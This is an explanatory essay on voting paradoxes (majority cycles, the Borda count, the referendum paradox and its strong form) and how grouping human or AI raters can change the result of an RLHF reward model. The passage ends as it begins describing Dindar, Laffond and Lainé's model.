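# Voting paradoxes with more than two options, and how grouping raters changes a reward model

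## Majority contests, rankings and reward models

A country can count all its ballots together, or it can count them within each district and then combine the district results. The two procedures can produce different outcomes from the same ballots. With two options, this discrepancy is called the referendum paradox. With three or more, majority preferences can also form a cycle, and dividing the voters into groups can create or hide such a cycle. These problems belong to social choice theory, the part of economics and mathematics that studies how individual preferences combine into a collective decision.

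A similar problem arises in training AI language models. Developers collect many judgements about which of two responses to a question is better, and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single number that guides further training. The people who supply the judgements disagree, and they can be grouped by country, language or the contractor that employs them. As in an election, the result might change if each group reported separately.

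A "rater" here is a person or model that compares or scores AI outputs. An "option" is one of the things being compared, such as a candidate, a policy or an AI response.

### Counting majorities

If each voter ranks the options from best to worst, the full list of their rankings is called a profile. The ranking ABC puts A first, B second and C last. A profile records only the order of the options, so a voter who finds A slightly better than B and one who finds B intolerable both appear in it as "A above B".

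In a head-to-head contest between A and B, only the order in which voters rank those two options counts. A beats B if more voters rank A above B than B above A, and the difference is A's margin over B. An option that beats every other option head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. If A is a Condorcet winner, the voters who rank it above B need not be the same people who rank it above C.

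There may be no Condorcet winner at all. The smallest example has three voters:

- Voter 1: ABC
- Voter 2: BCA
- Voter 3: CAB

Voters 1 and 3 rank A above B, voters 1 and 2 rank B above C, and voters 2 and 3 rank C above A. Every contest therefore ends two to one, and the results form a majority cycle. Each voter has a consistent ranking, so the cycle exists only in the collective result. Whichever option the three adopt, two of them prefer the same alternative. Cycles appear to be uncommon in large public elections, but majority voting does not rule them out.

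A Condorcet rule is any voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. When a cycle of majorities leaves no Condorcet winner, these rules may elect different options. One of them, minimax, elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat has the smallest margin. In the three-voter example, minimax produces a three-way tie, as must any rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally.

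The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, scores options by their position in each voter's ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0, and the option with the highest total wins. This method does not always elect the Condorcet winner. If three voters rank ABC and two rank BCA, A beats B and C by three votes to two each, so A is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda totals are 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so B wins the Borda count.

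The reason lies in the margins. A voter's points for an option equal the number of options that the voter ranks below it, so a Borda total is just the number of head-to-head votes an option collects over all its contests. For three options and n voters without ties:

Borda total of X = n + (sum of X's two margins) / 2

In the example, B has margins of −1 against A and +5 against C, so its score is 5 + 4/2 = 7. A has two margins of +1, so its score is 6. B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. A Condorcet rule would pick A here because A won both of its contests, regardless of the margins.

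With two options, there is one majority contest, so no cycle can form and the Borda winner is the majority winner. This explains the attention to "non-binary" votes, meaning votes with more than two options. A vote between two options is still binary if the voters split equally or if the voting model lets a voter rank the two options as tied.

### From comparisons to a reward

The standard way to train a model on raters' judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). First, a rater reads two responses to a prompt, which is the text a user might type, and says which is better. This judgement is relative. Lambert points out in the chapter on preference data that the chosen response often can't be called correct in any absolute sense, and that both responses may be right or both wrong.

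Interfaces differ in how much they let raters express. A common five-point scale runs from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". An eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work had no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. In that project, as in others that Lambert describes, developers then reduced each answer to a win for one response before fitting the reward model. This discards the strength of the preference, much as a ranked ballot does.

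The next step fits the scores. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The usual assumption, which Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set beside the standard model of voting, is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities.

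Maximum likelihood then selects the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If A and B are the only pair and 75 of 100 raters choose A, the best fit predicts a 75% chance of choosing A, which requires r(A) − r(B) = ln(75/25), or about 1.1. The result is the same whether every rater picks A three times in four or three-quarters of the raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, because the formula treats both cases as noise around one shared score.

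With three options, the Bradley-Terry model restricts which percentages can occur together. Suppose 75% of raters choose A over B and 75% choose B over C. The odds are three to one in each comparison, and the model multiplies them to predict odds of nine to one, or 90%, for A over C. If only 60% choose A over C, no set of scores reproduces all three percentages, and the fitted scores can only approximate them. A majority cycle is the extreme case. If majorities choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no scores can match all three preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. The fitted scores will still put the options in some order or tie them.

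In practice developers do not store a separate score for each response. The reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average, over all comparisons, of

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function. This is the maximum-likelihood fit in another form: the quantity is small when the chosen response has the clearly higher score and large when the network has the order wrong. In the standard version no term records who made the comparison.

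The last component is the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the language model being trained. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but it makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

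### Human raters, AI judges and automatic checks

Human comparisons are still widely used in 2026, but they are no longer the only kind. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF, though it notes that companies disclose little about their process. The main alternative source of comparisons is another AI model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model receives two responses and a written principle, then picks the response that is better according to that principle. Fitting and training then proceed as they do with human comparisons.

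Cost explains much of the shift. In the 2026 online edition of the textbook, Lambert writes that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Academic studies often find that the cheaper comparisons perform about as well, but leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Lambert concludes that AI feedback has not fully replaced it. The proportions of human and AI feedback used in the latest models are not public, so the evidence does not establish that human raters have become irrelevant or that they still decide everything.

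Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while those of AI judges have little noise but more bias. If that is right, ten thousand comparisons from one AI judge are more like ten thousand copies of one voter's ballot, all with the same bias, than the views of ten thousand voters.

Some training signals involve no such collective judgement. A program can often check whether an answer in mathematics or code is correct, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) credits rewards based on such checks with an important part in the success of recent reasoning models. Where no automatic check exists, the two dominant forms of supervision are preference comparisons and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). The voting problem is plainest in comparisons, and it matters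 most for qualities that no program can verify, such as tone, tact or fair treatment of a contested question.

### How far a reward model resembles an election

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe preference-based training as implicit voting. A procedure that combines comparisons from people who disagree acts as a voting rule, even if its designers did not intend to choose one. The research An and Du review most often identifies that rule with the Borda count. The parts of preference-based training correspond to those of an election as follows.

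| Voting | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Voter | Rater |
| Candidate or policy | Response to a prompt |
| A voter's ranking of all candidates | A rater's choices between some pairs of responses |
| Collective ranking | Order of the fitted scores |

The parallel in the third row is imperfect, because textbook voters rank every candidate and raters do not. Dai and Fleisig stress that each rater sees a small subset of the responses, each response reaches a small subset of the raters, and nothing guarantees which raters judge which responses. This can reverse a majority. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, but only 20 of the 60 judge the pair, along with all of the 40. B then wins by 40 to 20, and a Bradley-Terry fit to that pair puts B ahead by ln 2, about 0.7. The standard fit also gives a rater who completes 500 comparisons a hundred times the weight of one who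 completes five.

The options fit the election analogy even less closely, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a prompt has endless possible responses. The reward model must also score responses that the policy produces and no rater has seen. Dai and Fleisig therefore treat the prompt and response together as the option, since the aim is one function that can score any such pair. But raters compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices give no direct evidence of how a good answer to one prompt should score against a good answer to another. Those relative scores depend on how the network generalises.

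A reward model can therefore go wrong in two ways. It may misjudge what the raters would have said about a new response, or it may predict each rater's judgment correctly but combine the judgments badly. Dai and Fleisig argued in 2024 that research on RLHF had concentrated almost entirely on the first problem, which is reasonable only as long as raters do not meaningfully disagree. More data on the same pairs from the same mix of raters will not fix the second problem.

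Definitions from voting theory need care when applied to reward models. Dai and Fleisig propose a version of the Condorcet requirement: if A's advantage over B, averaged over the whole population of raters, exceeds some threshold, then the reward model's score for A must exceed its score for B by more than that threshold. They intend the average to capture majority preference, but an average and a majority can favour different options. Suppose two raters value A one unit above B and a third values B three units above A. A wins the head-to-head contest by two to one, but the average advantage is one-third of a unit in B's favour. With the threshold at zero, the reward model must score B higher, although A is the Condorcet winner.

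## The referendum paradox with two options

Nine people vote on two options, A and B, in three groups of three:

- Group 1: A, A, B
- Group 2: A, A, B
- Group 3: B, B, B

A direct count of all nine votes gives B five and A four. A two-stage count first finds the majority in each group, then the majority of the groups. Groups 1 and 2 choose A and group 3 chooses B, so A wins by two groups to one.

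The name "referendum paradox" suits a country that holds an advisory referendum and then leaves the decision to its parliament. *Assessing the probability of the referendum paradox* (Lahrach and Merlin, 2010) repeats an example by the political scientist Hannu Nurmi. A country has 62 million voters in 200 districts of 310,000, and each district has one representative, who follows the local majority. In 150 districts, 110,000 people vote yes and 200,000 vote no. In the other 50, all 310,000 vote yes. Yes wins the referendum by 32 million votes (150 × 110,000 + 50 × 310,000) to 30 million, but parliament rejects the proposal by 150 to 50.

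The paradox can occur even when districts are not unanimous. In *Asymptotic probability of majority inversion under a general binomial voting model*, Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2021) use an example of three states with 100 voters each, which split 60 to 40, 70 to 30 and 10 to 90 between Blue and Red. Blue wins two of the three states with 140 of the 300 votes.

### How small a minority can win

Take 2m + 1 groups with 2q + 1 voters each, so that ties cannot occur. To win the two-stage count, an option needs m + 1 groups, and in each of them it needs q + 1 votes. It needs no votes at all anywhere else. The smallest winning share is therefore

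(m + 1)(q + 1) / ((2m + 1)(2q + 1))

This share is 4/9 for three groups of three, so the nine-vote example is as extreme as its size allows. It falls to 36/121, or about 30%, for eleven groups of eleven. It approaches one quarter as the groups become larger and more numerous, because the winner needs little more than half the votes in little more than half the groups. In Nurmi's country, 155,001 votes in each of 101 districts would be enough, or about 15.7 million votes (25.3% of the total). The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider mentioned this "25%–75% rule" in passing as early as 1942, according to Miller (2011) in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*.

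The limit of one quarter assumes groups of equal size. If two groups have three voters each and a third has 93, an option can win two of the three groups with four of the 99 votes. Adding another stage also lowers the limit. If districts decide each province's result and provinces decide the country's, an option can win with just over half the votes in just over half the districts of just over half the provinces, or about one eighth of all votes.

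### What a group result leaves out

A group's result shows which option won but not by how much. The direct count adds A's margins over B in all the groups, while the two-stage count first replaces each positive margin with +1 and each negative one with −1. In the nine-vote example, the margins are +1, +1 and −3, which add up to −1, so B wins the direct count. The two-stage count changes the −3 to −1, which makes the total +1, so A wins.

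The two counts can disagree only if the option that wins more groups wins them by smaller margins, on average, than its rival wins the others. In Nurmi's example, no leads by 90,000 votes in each of 150 districts, for a total of 13.5 million. Yes leads by 310,000 in each of 50 others, for a total of 15.5 million, and so wins the referendum by 2 million votes. If each representative reported the district's margin instead of casting a single vote, the sum would equal yes's margin in the direct count.

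The result then depends on how the votes are grouped as well as on how many each option gets. The same four votes for A and five for B could form the groups (A, B, B), (A, B, B) and (A, A, B), and B would win both the overall vote and a majority of the groups. Anyone who draws the boundaries with some knowledge of the votes can exploit this, as politicians do when they gerrymander districts.

Real elections often add a second distortion, because the groups carry unequal weights. In a US presidential election, each state has as many electors as it has members of the House of Representatives, plus two, and almost every state gives all its electors to the candidate with the most votes there. In 2000 Al Gore received 48.4% of the national vote and George W. Bush 47.9%, but Bush won by 271 electors to 266. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002) calculate in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S.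 Presidential Type Election* that Gore would have won by 225 to 211 without the two extra electors per state. So the loss of state margins would not have reversed that election without the extra electors.

Barthélémy, Martin and Piggins (2011), in *U.S. Presidential Elections and the Referendum Paradox*, used actual voting data to test whether better weights would solve the problem. They varied the method of dividing House seats among the states, the number of seats, and the fixed bonus. Some changes, including the apportionment method associated with Thomas Jefferson, would have made Gore president, but no reform they considered prevented the paradox in general. This is because the counts can disagree even when the groups have equal sizes and equal weights, as in the nine-vote example.

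### How often the two counts disagree

A constructed example proves that the paradox can happen, but not how often. Calculating its frequency requires an assumption about how votes arise, and two assumptions dominate the literature. Under impartial culture (IC), each voter chooses an option by tossing a fair coin. Under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), as Feix and colleagues apply it, every vote total for A within a district, from zero to all the votes, is equally likely, and the districts are independent of each other. A district with 90% support for A is as likely as one with 50% under IAC, whereas large districts split almost evenly under IC.

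For IAC by district, with N large districts of equal size, the probability has a compact form. Suppose A wins k particular districts, more than half of them. Its lead in each of these, as a fraction of the largest possible lead, is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so is its deficit in each of the N − k districts it loses. A loses the direct count if its leads add up to less than its deficits. Replacing each deficit v by 1 − v turns this into the condition that N independent random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than N − k. Write F(N − k) for the probability of that event. Then

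P = 2^(1−N) × sum over all k from just above N/2 to N − 1 of [C(N, k) × F(N − k)]

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose the k districts. With three districts only k = 2 matters. There are three ways to choose the two districts, and three random numbers add up to less than 1 with probability 1/6, so P = 1/4 × 3 × 1/6 = 1/8.

Feix and colleagues found exact values for three, four and five districts under both assumptions. The formula reproduces their IAC values and gives the remaining ones in the table.

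| Equal districts | IC (coin tosses) | IAC by district |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| 6 | – | 3.8% |
| 7 | – | 15.0% |
| 9 | – | 15.4% |
| Limit for many districts | 20.6% | 16.7% |

Reversals are less common with an even number of districts because a tie between districts does not count as a reversal. With four districts, the loser of the direct count has to win three. Ties become rarer as the number of districts grows, and the gap between odd and even numbers closes.

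Other figures have been published for five or more districts. *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis* (Wilson and Pritchard, 2012; first published in a journal in 2007) gives 15.9% for five districts, 20.4% for seven and 27.0% for nine. These figures led Wilson and Pritchard to doubt that the probability settles near 16.5%, as Feix and colleagues had inferred from simulations. But their printed conditions require a district's winner to have at least half of its votes and set no upper limit, so a candidate could receive more than 100% of a district's votes. The omission does not affect the result for three or four districts, since a candidate with such a lead could not lose the direct count, but with five or more it allows impossible results. Removing the upper limit from the derivation above gives 61/384 for five districts and 9,409/46,080 for seven, exactly Wilson and Pritchard's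 fractions. *Three ways to compute accurately the probability of the referendum paradox* (Lepelley, Merlin and Rouet, 2011) also explains the disagreement and adds further methods of calculation.

The limit was proved much earlier. De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion*, credit Kenneth May with a 1948 proof that the probability under IAC by district rises to 1/6 as the number of districts grows through odd values. A short argument gives both this limit and the one under IC. With many districts, the national vote margin and the lead in districts won behave like two normally distributed quantities with some correlation ρ, which have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. This probability is 1/6 under IAC by district, where ρ is √3/2, and 20.6% under IC, where ρ is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Adding districts does not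 eliminate the paradox, because the correlation between the vote margin in a district and which side wins it stays the same.

These percentages may not apply to real electorates, because both assumptions give the two options equal chances, which makes close results typical. Feix and colleagues also modelled elections with a favourite. If support for A averages 52% across 51 districts and varies evenly within ten points of that average, the counts disagree about 7% of the time. If the average is 53%, they disagree about 1.5% of the time.

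Correlation between districts matters even more. The original form of IAC draws one level of support for the whole country, and each voter then votes independently with that probability. For three districts of n voters, de Mouzon and colleagues estimate the chance of a reversal at about 0.13 divided by the square root of n, which is roughly 0.1% for districts of 10,000. National support is rarely close enough to 50% for chance differences between large districts to cause a reversal. The theoretical probability can therefore range from almost zero to a fifth, depending on how similar the groups are and how close the vote is.

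American presidential elections fit this pattern. Miller counts three reversals, in 1876, 1888 and 2000, among the 46 elections from 1828 to 2008. All three were among the 12 elections with a popular margin of about three percentage points or less. A fourth reversal occurred in 2016. Miller also shifted every state's result in each election by the same number of points to find the range of national vote shares in which the popular winner would lose. That range averaged about three-quarters of a point. Gore's 50.27% of the two-party vote in 2000 fell just inside that year's range.

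Lahrach and Merlin studied a larger sample, from French cantonal elections, in which voters choose the councils of the country's departments. The sample covered 93 departments in seven election years between 1985 and 2004. On the first of their four measures, the paradox appeared in an average of 6.42 departments per election year, or about 7%. In Aveyron in 2004, for instance, the right won 14 of the 23 seats at stake, although the left's nine winners received more votes in total than the right's 14. This measure excludes votes for losing candidates, so the 7% is better evidence that reversals recur in ordinary elections than of how often they occur.

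### Votes divided by issue

Two other paradoxes look similar but involve dividing the votes differently. Suppose each of five voters agrees with either party X or party Y on each of three issues.

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Party the voter supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |

If each voter supports the party they agree with on more issues, X wins the election by three votes to two, even though on each issue three of the five voters agree with Y. This is Ostrogorski's paradox, named after the political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski. If the voters instead decide each issue separately, Y's position wins all three times, and voters 1, 2 and 3 lose on two of the three issues. A majority of the voters has then lost on a majority of the issues, which is Anscombe's paradox, named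 after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

The arithmetic resembles that of the nine-vote example, because each voter's choice of party discards the difference between agreeing with it on two issues and agreeing on three. *Voting paradoxes and referenda* (Nurmi, 1998) examines how such paradoxes relate to each other. The referendum paradox differs in that it concerns one question and a division of people, whereas Ostrogorski's and Anscombe's paradoxes concern several questions and a division of opinions. Splitting raters by country can produce a referendum paradox in their choice between two responses. Asking each rater to judge accuracy, tone and brevity separately, and then combining the verdicts, raises the problem in Ostrogorski's and Anscombe's paradoxes, even if nobody divides the raters into groups.

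### The case for discarding margins

Calling the two-stage result a reversal assumes that the direct count is the right standard, which defenders of federal systems can reject. A federation unites member states as well as individual citizens, and its founders may want each state to count once so that enormous majorities in one region don't outweigh smaller majorities everywhere else. In Nurmi's example, the direct count lets 50 unanimous districts impose a proposal on 150 that each reject it by almost two to one. Ignoring margins also has a practical advantage, because unusually high turnout or a disputed count in one state can affect only that state's result.

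Barthélémy and colleagues accept that the Electoral College may have benefits that outweigh the paradox, but they identify a drawback in how it treats anonymity. Social choice theorists commonly require that only the votes matter, not the identity or residence of the people who cast them. A two-stage count violates this requirement because two voters in different districts can change the winner by exchanging ballots. A federalist can reply that a federation is meant to take residence into account.

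The claim that a two-stage count requires broad support is harder to defend, because at the one-quarter limit the winner can have a bare majority in just over half the districts and no supporters in the rest. Switzerland avoids this problem by requiring constitutional amendments to win both a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, so a minority of voters can block a change but cannot impose one. This works because the existing constitution stays in force if the two majorities disagree, whereas a choice between two presidential candidates has no such default.

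The federal argument also applies only to groups with a claim to be represented separately. Raters who share a language or a country might have such a claim if developers want a model to be acceptable in each community, but raters whom a contractor happened to hire in the same week do not. Discarding the margin in such a batch, or in a small panel that reports only its majority label, loses information about the raters' preferences without protecting anyone.

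## The paradox with three or more options

With three options there are three pairwise majority contests, and grouping the voters can reverse the result of one without changing the others. The grouped vote may therefore elect a different option from the direct count, or elect the same option but put a different one second. It may also produce no winner, because the group majorities form a cycle that is absent from the direct count.

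Laffond and Lainé (2000), in *Representation in majority tournaments*, extended the referendum paradox beyond yes-or-no questions. They studied majority decisions in an electorate divided into equally represented constituencies, and showed that every Condorcet rule is sensitive to where the boundaries are. Dividing a single constituency into several can change the outcome entirely. An example with nine raters is enough to show how this happens.

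### Nine raters in three groups

Suppose nine raters rank three responses to the same prompt:

- 2 raters: ABC
- 2 raters: BCA
- 2 raters: CAB
- 3 raters: BAC

In the direct count, B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2, and A beats C by 5 to 4. The collective ranking is therefore BAC, and B is the Condorcet winner. Five of the nine raters put B first, so B also wins under plurality, where each rater names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins. B wins the Borda count too, with 12 points to 9 for A and 6 for C.

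Now divide the raters into three groups of three. Each group holds its own three contests and passes on the resulting ranking, and the groups then vote as if each were a single rater. One possible division gives these results:

| Group | A or B | B or C | A or C | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, CAB, BAC | A 2–1 | B 2–1 | A 2–1 | ABC |
| ABC, CAB, BAC | A 2–1 | B 2–1 | A 2–1 | ABC |
| BCA, BCA, BAC | B 3–0 | B 3–0 | C 2–1 | BCA |
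| Count of groups | A 2–1 | B 3–0 | A 2–1 | ABC |

A wins two groups and the two-stage count, although most raters put B first. The cause is the same as with two options. The four raters who prefer A to B are split into pairs across two groups, and each pair wins its group by one vote. Three of the five raters who prefer B are together in the last group, where two would have been enough to win.

Suppose instead that raters with identical rankings stay together, and each such pair gets one BAC rater as its third member:

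| Group | A or B | B or C | A or C | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, ABC, BAC | A 2–1 | B 3–0 | A 3–0 | ABC |
| BCA, BCA, BAC | B 3–0 | B 3–0 | C 2–1 | BCA |
| CAB, CAB, BAC | A 2–1 | C 2–1 | C 2–1 | CAB |
| Count of groups | A 2–1 | B 2–1 | C 2–1 | Cycle |

Every group has a consistent ranking here, and so do the nine raters as a whole. The cycle exists only between the groups. A developer who saw only the three group rankings would conclude that the raters have no collective favourite, even though five of the nine share the same favourite.

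A different division leaves B in first place:

| Group | A or B | B or C | A or C | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAC, BAC, ABC | B 2–1 | B 3–0 | A 3–0 | BAC |
| BAC, BCA, BCA | B 3–0 | B 3–0 | C 2–1 | BCA |
| ABC, CAB, CAB | A 3–0 | C 2–1 | C 2–1 | CAB |
| Count of groups | B 2–1 | B 2–1 | C 2–1 | BCA |

The groups pick the right winner but rank C above A, while the direct count ranks A above C. This mistake about second place wouldn't matter in an election for one office, but it matters in a reward model, which scores every response.

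These results depend on which contests a grouping reverses. To win a contest between groups, an option needs two votes in each of two groups, so it needs at least four supporters. A has exactly four against B, and C has exactly four against A, so grouping can reverse either contest. C has only two supporters against B, so no grouping into threes can reverse that contest, and C can never win overall.

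There are 280 ways to divide nine raters into three groups of three. A beats B among the groups only if two of the groups each contain two of A's four supporters. Those supporters can pair off in 3 ways, and the other five raters can supply a third member for each pair in 5 × 4 = 20 ways, so A beats B in 60 divisions. By the same arithmetic, C beats A in 60 divisions. Both reversals occur in 10 divisions.

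| Contests reversed | Result of the two-stage count | Divisions out of 280 |
|---|---|---|
| None | BAC | 170 |
| A against B | ABC | 50 |
| A against C | BCA | 50 |
| Both | Cycle | 10 |

In some of these divisions, a group consists of one ABC, one BCA and one CAB rater, so its own majority preferences form a cycle. The table assumes that such a group reports its three pairwise majority results instead of a ranking.

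If raters were assigned to groups at random, B would still win about 79% of the time, A would win about 18% of the time, and a cycle would appear in fewer than 4% of cases. But raters are seldom grouped at random. People who share a language or an employer may also share opinions, and the division that puts raters with identical rankings together is one of the ten that produce a cycle.

### Why it takes a third option

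In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2018) gives a general account of when majority voting turns consistent individual opinions into an inconsistent collective one. He treats a ranking as a set of yes-or-no answers. With two options, the only question is whether A ranks above B, and either answer is consistent. With three options, there are three questions and eight possible sets of answers, of which six are rankings and two are cycles.

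Transitivity excludes the cycles. It requires that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Equivalently, at least one of three statements must hold: B is above A, C is above B, or A is above C. By Grandi's theorem, majority voting always gives a consistent result if the conditions on a consistent opinion can be reduced to lists of at most two statements, where at least one statement in each list must hold. It can fail if some condition needs a list of three.

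If every voter accepts at least one of two statements, the majority cannot reject both. Otherwise one majority would reject the first statement and another would reject the second. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, and that voter would have rejected both statements. Three majorities need not share a voter. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any two of these majorities share one voter, but no voter belongs to all three.

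A two-stage count uses majority voting within groups and then between them, so a cycle can arise at either stage. A cycle can arise between groups even if every group's own ranking is consistent. Requiring a strict ranking from each group therefore removes cycles within groups, usually through a rule for breaking them, but doesn't prevent a cycle between groups.

### When grouping hides a cycle

The opposite case needs a profile whose direct count is already cyclic. Take four ABC raters, three BCA raters and two CAB raters. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. There is no Condorcet winner. One way of grouping the nine produces one all the same:

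| Group | A or B | B or C | A or C | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, ABC, BCA | A 2–1 | B 3–0 | A 2–1 | ABC |
| ABC, ABC, BCA | A 2–1 | B 3–0 | A 2–1 | ABC |
| BCA, CAB, CAB | A 2–1 | C 2–1 | C 3–0 | CAB |
| Count of groups | A 3–0 | B 2–1 | A 2–1 | ABC |

A now beats C by two groups to one. Three of the five raters who prefer C to A are in the same group, and a pair of ABC raters outvotes each of the other two. The margins in the other contests are too large for any grouping into threes to reverse, so the cycle disappears exactly when the four ABC raters form two pairs in separate groups. This happens in 60 of the 280 possible divisions, and A wins in all 60.

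This isn't obviously harmful. In the direct count, A loses only one contest, by a single vote, so minimax would also elect A. The groups' choice is defensible, but the group results leave out the fact that five of the nine raters prefer C to A.

Grouping can have a larger effect when there are more raters. Suppose 49 raters work in seven groups of seven, and 17 of them rank ABC, 16 BCA and 16 CAB. The direct count is a cycle, in which every option loses one contest by about two to one. If four BCA raters are placed in each of four groups, they form an absolute majority there, so those groups rank BCA. Four of the seven groups are enough to make BCA the overall result, and B wins although 33 of the 49 raters prefer A to B. Spreading sixteen ABC raters across four groups in the same way makes the result ABC, and doing so with the CAB raters makes it CAB. Whoever assigns the raters to groups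 can therefore make any of the three options win, with a consistent ranking each time. This makes a consistent ranking from the groups poor evidence that the direct count has no cycle.

Cycles also make it unclear what the two-stage count should match. With two options, the direct count has one natural winner. With three or more options, Nurmi observes in *Democratic Deficit and the Majority Rule*, the will of the people can depend on the procedure used to find it. In an example from Nurmi's earlier article on referenda, three direct counts of the same votes produce three different winners. 40% of voters rank the options ACB, 35% rank them BCA and 25% rank them CBA. Plurality elects A. A runoff between the two leading options elects B, because the CBA voters move to B and give it 60%. C is the Condorcet winner, with 60% against A and 65% against B.

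Whether a grouping elected the wrong option therefore depends on the rule that defines the right one. For the profile in which five of nine raters put B first, plurality, Borda and every Condorcet rule elect B, so it is hard to see A's victory as anything but a distortion. For the profile with four ABC, three BCA and two CAB raters, the rules disagree even without groups. Plurality and minimax elect A, while A and B tie under Borda with 10 points each.

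### How little support a winner can have

With two options and many large groups of equal size, just over a quarter of the votes can be enough to win. Extra options don't lower this figure if groups and raters decide everything by head-to-head majorities, because the figure applies to each contest separately. To beat every rival, option A must be preferred to each of them by more than a quarter of all raters, but these can be different raters for each rival.

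Plurality has a lower limit. Suppose there are m options, groups of equal size, and plurality voting both within and between the groups. To win a group outright, an option needs more than 1/m of its votes, because with 1/m or less some rival has at least as many. By the same reasoning it needs more than 1/m of the groups. Its share of all votes must therefore be greater than

1/m × 1/m = 1/m²

It can come as close to this as one likes. Take mp + 1 groups of mq + 1 voters. In p + 1 of the groups, A gets q + 1 votes and each rival gets q. Each rival wins p of the remaining groups, where A gets no votes. A then has more groups than anyone else, with a vote share of

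(p + 1)(q + 1) / ((mp + 1)(mq + 1))

Suppose there are three options and ten groups of ten voters (p = q = 3). A wins four groups with 4 votes in each, against 3 each for B and C, while B and C win three groups each with all ten votes. A is elected with 16 votes, against 42 each for B and C. With a hundred groups of a hundred, A's share of the vote falls to 11.6%, and the limit is 1/9, or 11.1%. The limit is 4% with five options and 25% in the familiar case of two (m = 2).

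Both plurality voting and grouping contribute to these low figures. Even in a single direct count, plurality can elect an option with little more than 1/m of the votes when its rivals split the rest. The group stage then multiplies that share by 1/m again. Borda raised an objection to plurality at the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. In his example, which Nurmi reproduces, four voters rank ABC, three BCA and two CBA, so A wins with four votes although B and C would each beat it by 5 to 4. An option that wins the grouped vote with 16 votes in a hundred can do far worse against its rivals, since the other 84 voters may all rank it last. In that case, it would lose to both rivals in every group if the groups held head-to-head contests.

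Adding options makes it easier for a weak option to win, but it doesn't raise the vote share a strong favourite needs to be sure of winning. For two options, Nurmi put the share of the vote that rules out a contrary majority of representatives at close to three-quarters. The same figure holds under plurality with any number of options. A favourite that fails to win outright has won at most half of the groups, since some rival won at least as many. It can have every vote in those groups but at most half the votes in the others, so its total is at most 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of the votes.

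With head-to-head majorities, unanimous preferences also survive grouping. If every rater prefers A to B, then every group does too, and B can't beat A in the two-stage count. This can fail when each option is a package of decisions. In *Referendum Paradox for Party-List Proportional Representation*, Dindar, Laffond and Lainé (2020) consider parties whose supporters decide the party's position on each of several yes-or-no issues by majority vote. Voters prefer platforms they disagree with on fewer issues. With enough voters and issues, the party-list election can produce an outcome that is worse than that of separate referendums for some voters and better for none, even if parties get seats in proportion to their votes.

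### When every grouping gives a different result

Most groupings of the profile with three BAC raters still elect B, so someone who suspects a distortion there could shuffle the groups a few times and see which option wins most often. Dindar, Laffond and Lainé (2017) prove in *The strong referendum paradox* that this does not always work, because for some profiles no division of the voters gives the same result as the direct count.

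Their model has the following steps:

1. Each voter has a weak order over a finite list of options, which is a ranking that may contain ties.
2. The voters belong to districts. The set of districts is given, and the assignment of voters to them can vary.
3. In each district, an aggregation rule turns the voters' rankings into one district preference.
4. A voting rule selects one or more options from the list of district preferences.

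The ordinary referendum paradox holds for a profile if at least one assignment of voters to districts gives a different result from a direct election. The strong referendum paradox holds if every assignment does.

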